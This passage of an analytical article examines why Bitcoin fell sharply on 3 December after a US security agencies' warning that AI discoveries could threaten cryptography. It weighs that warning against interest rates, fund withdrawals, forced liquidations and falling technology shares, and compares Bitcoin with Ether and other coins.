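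A liquidation total counts the full value of the positions closed, not just the money traders lost. Dan's trade would add more than $50,000 to the total, though he lost about $6,000. The total also leaves out most bitcoin owners, because they had borrowed nothing. The fall from $59,000 to $51,000 took about $160 billion off the value of all bitcoins, more than 70 times the larger liquidation figure.

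That $160 billion is a loss on paper. Holders realise a loss only when they sell coins for less than they paid. Someone who bought at $30,000 and sold at the bottom on 3 December still made about $21,000 per coin. A seller who had bought at around $121,000 in early October 2025 would have realised a loss of about $70,000 per coin, most of which had built up before the NSA's warning became public. Neither Inquisitr nor Crypto With Block gives a total for realised losses that day. To calculate one, analysts would have to estimate from the blockchain what each seller had paid.

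### What else was pushing prices down

Bitcoin had been falling for a month before the warning, losing almost a quarter of its value between 2 November and 2 December. In November it fell to about $55,500, then a two-year low.

Falling AI shares were one likely reason for Bitcoin's fall, as investors cutting risk often sell Bitcoin and technology shares together. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November. Bitcoin fell 5.23% between that morning and the next. Reuters attributed the fall in shares to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and the effect of the US midterm elections on data centre construction, none of which concerns Bitcoin's signatures. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St., and Bitcoin lost 29% between 6 October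 and 1 December.

Bitcoin may therefore have suffered both from the worry that AI wouldn't earn back the money spent on it and from the opposite worry that AI was good enough at mathematics to break Bitcoin's signatures.

Investors had also been taking money out of Bitcoin funds, which hold bitcoins and whose shares trade on the stock market. They withdrew $4.2 billion over ten trading days, from 17 November to 1 December, according to Farside Investors figures cited by Crypto With Block. At around $60,000 a coin, that is about 70,000 bitcoins that others had to buy. Yet the price fell only 4% between 19 November and 1 December, during most of the withdrawals. On 2 December, the day of the announcement, the funds took in about $190 million.

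Interest rates also put pressure on crypto prices. By 3 December there was renewed talk that the US Federal Reserve might raise its rate by half a percentage point, and the yield on ten-year government bonds was back above 5%. Bitcoin pays no interest, so higher rates make it less attractive to hold. At 5%, someone with $50,000 in bitcoin gives up $2,500 a year that a government bond would pay.

There was other bad crypto news that week. USD1, a digital dollar issued by World Liberty Financial, fell to about 94 cents on 28 November before recovering. On 30 November Trump Media borrowed $450 million against its bitcoins and told regulators it would look for opportunities to turn others into cash. One of its two loans lets the lender demand more collateral if Bitcoin falls to certain prices, so a drop could force a large holder to raise money quickly.

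CoinDesk reported that four wallets untouched since around 2010 also moved 50 bitcoins each on 3 December. Those 200 coins were worth about $10 million, too little to affect the price even if someone had sold them all. The transfers could affect it only by adding to the security scare, if people took them as a sign that a thief had broken Satoshi-era keys. Similar coins had moved in September and November without anyone reporting broken keys.

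### Did the security warning cause the fall?

James Butterfill, head of research at the crypto fund manager CoinShares, told CNBC that the selling was "driven in significant part by fears around cryptographic security". Jayke Kyndrede of the trading firm QCP Group said the concerns had "unsettled the market", but stressed that there was no public evidence of a break. CoinDesk called the NSA's release a main catalyst, alongside the old wallets and talk of higher rates.

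Headlines such as Euronews' *Bitcoin plunges to two-year low after NSA warns AI discoveries threaten cryptography* (2026) give the order of events, but the order alone can't show how much of the fall the warning caused. The old coins moved on the same morning, talk of higher rates had just returned, and Bitcoin had already fallen 2.3% in the day before the announcement. In a hypothetical case where the warning alone would have cut the price by 5% and forced sales then took off another 6%, the warning would have set off the crash but directly caused less than half of it. The timing doesn't rule out a split like that.

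It is also hard to say which part of the news traders reacted to. The agencies published their statement on Wednesday, and bitcoin trades all night, but the steepest reported falls came on Thursday. Filippo Valsorda's reading of the advisory and Matthew Prince's posts appeared in between, and may have frightened traders more than the cautious official text. Adam Back called the panic a reading comprehension mistake, because the NSA had already required a larger curve in 2022.

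Comparing assets is more informative than looking at timing. Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, IBM and IonQ, which sell security products or build quantum computers, rose 6% to 10% before the US market opened on 3 December. Higher interest rates would normally hurt shares like these, but demand for new cryptography would help them, so their rise supports Butterfill's reading.

In early 2026, Bitcoin was down 46% from its October 2025 peak, and people were already arguing over whether fear of quantum computers was responsible. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin’s 50% Slide* reports that Bitcoin developer Matt Corallo said Ether should do better than Bitcoin if that fear were driving the price. Ethereum's developers, unlike Bitcoin's, have a dated plan to replace the network's signatures.

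Between 7 October and 2 December, Ether lost about 36% and Bitcoin 29%. By Corallo's test, fear about signatures was not the main reason for that part of the decline. CoinDesk's figures for the morning of 3 December show the opposite pattern, with Ether down about 6% and Bitcoin more than 10%. Something specific to Bitcoin seems to have affected prices that day, and the security warning is the obvious candidate.

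The test is weaker for a break by AI than for one by a quantum computer. Ethereum's plan would help little if someone broke secp256k1 before the plan was finished, and most Ethereum accounts have already revealed their public keys. Forced selling may also have widened the gap on 3 December, because most of the liquidated positions were bets that Bitcoin would rise.

Other coins' prices don't clearly show that traders favored coins working toward quantum resistance. Zcash fell about 10% and Solana also fell sharply, though both are preparing quantum-resistance upgrades. Because neither is quantum-resistant yet, their prices are an imperfect guide to how coins marketed as quantum-resistant performed. Neither Inquisitr nor Crypto With Block gives prices for those coins.

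The warning probably set off the fall of 3 December, but it can't explain November, when Bitcoin fell much further in dollars and shares were falling too. The rumours about RSA that began around 16 November may have added to that decline. Some of the people withdrawing money from Bitcoin funds may have heard them, but the withdrawal figures don't record why people sold.

### How investors price a possible break

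If a break would make bitcoins worthless and has probability p, a bitcoin should be worth (1 − p) times its value without that risk. Raising p from 0% to 5% would cut the price by 5%, or by 2.5% if a break would only halve the price.

Bitcoin fell 22% between the mornings of 2 and 7 December. If fear of total loss explained the whole fall, investors would have had to raise their estimate of its probability by about 22 percentage points. Haseeb Qureshi's estimate in October implied only a 5% chance that anything would go wrong. Either investors had become much more worried than Qureshi, or much of the fall had other causes, such as forced selling. Investors also tend to demand extra compensation for a risk they can't estimate, which would lower the price further.

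The analysts quoted in December did not estimate the size of the danger. Geoff Kendrick, head of digital assets research at the bank Standard Chartered, forecast that Bitcoin would probably lose ground to other cryptocurrencies until people saw it dealing successfully with the risks from AI and quantum computers. The forecast concerns Bitcoin's share of the market, so it could come true even if prices rose. The first evidence is mixed, because on 3 December Bitcoin did worse than Ether but about as badly as Zcash.

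Butterfill thought Bitcoin and Ethereum, like banks and payment networks, needed credible plans for changing their cryptography. Brent Donnelly, the president of Spectra Markets, told Reuters that money in a hacked bank account would still be there the next day, but crypto might not be.

Some investors had left Bitcoin months earlier. In January, Bloomberg's *Jefferies’ Wood Drops Bitcoin on Threat From Quantum Computing* (2026) reported that Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, had removed a 10% holding of Bitcoin from a model portfolio. Wood was concerned that doubts about Bitcoin's security weakened the case for it as a long-term store of value, especially for pension-style investors. A danger that might arrive in 2032 can persuade a pension fund to sell, even though a trader who expects to sell next week can ignore it.

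### Why October's warnings moved prices so little

The simplest explanation is that traders did not believe a break was near. Drake had warned about quantum computers before, and Coinbase's head of cryptography had publicly dismissed the idea of a break within months, so traders who trusted Coinbase had no reason to sell.

Drake also named no flaw and was warning about something AI might find, so traders had nothing specific to react to. The US agencies named no algorithm in December either, but they said the weaknesses existed, and the price fell steeply.

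The source probably mattered more. Drake was speaking for himself, while the December announcement came from US security agencies and was backed by large technology companies. People who couldn't judge the mathematics could still see that these organisations were better placed to know than they were.

Bitcoin's price was almost the same on 20 November and 1 December, although in that time Scott Aaronson had published the rumour about RSA and Elon Musk had repeated it. The rumours had a large audience but no official confirmation, so this fits the idea that traders were waiting for an official source. It supports that idea only weakly, because the price may have fallen on the rumours and recovered between those dates.

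The market was also stronger in October. On the morning after the release, Bitcoin was 4.5% higher than a month earlier. By 2 December it was 23% lower than a month earlier, and many traders who had borrowed to bet on a recovery could absorb only a small further loss. The same warning could therefore have caused a larger fall in December than in October, even if people had believed it equally both times.

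Even if traders took Drake seriously, the price might have reacted only slightly in October. If they had raised their estimate of the chance of a total loss by one percentage point, the price should have fallen by about 1%, which is less than its usual daily change. Drake also did not advise anyone to sell. Concerned holders could keep their coins and move them to fresh addresses, which would have had no direct effect on the price.
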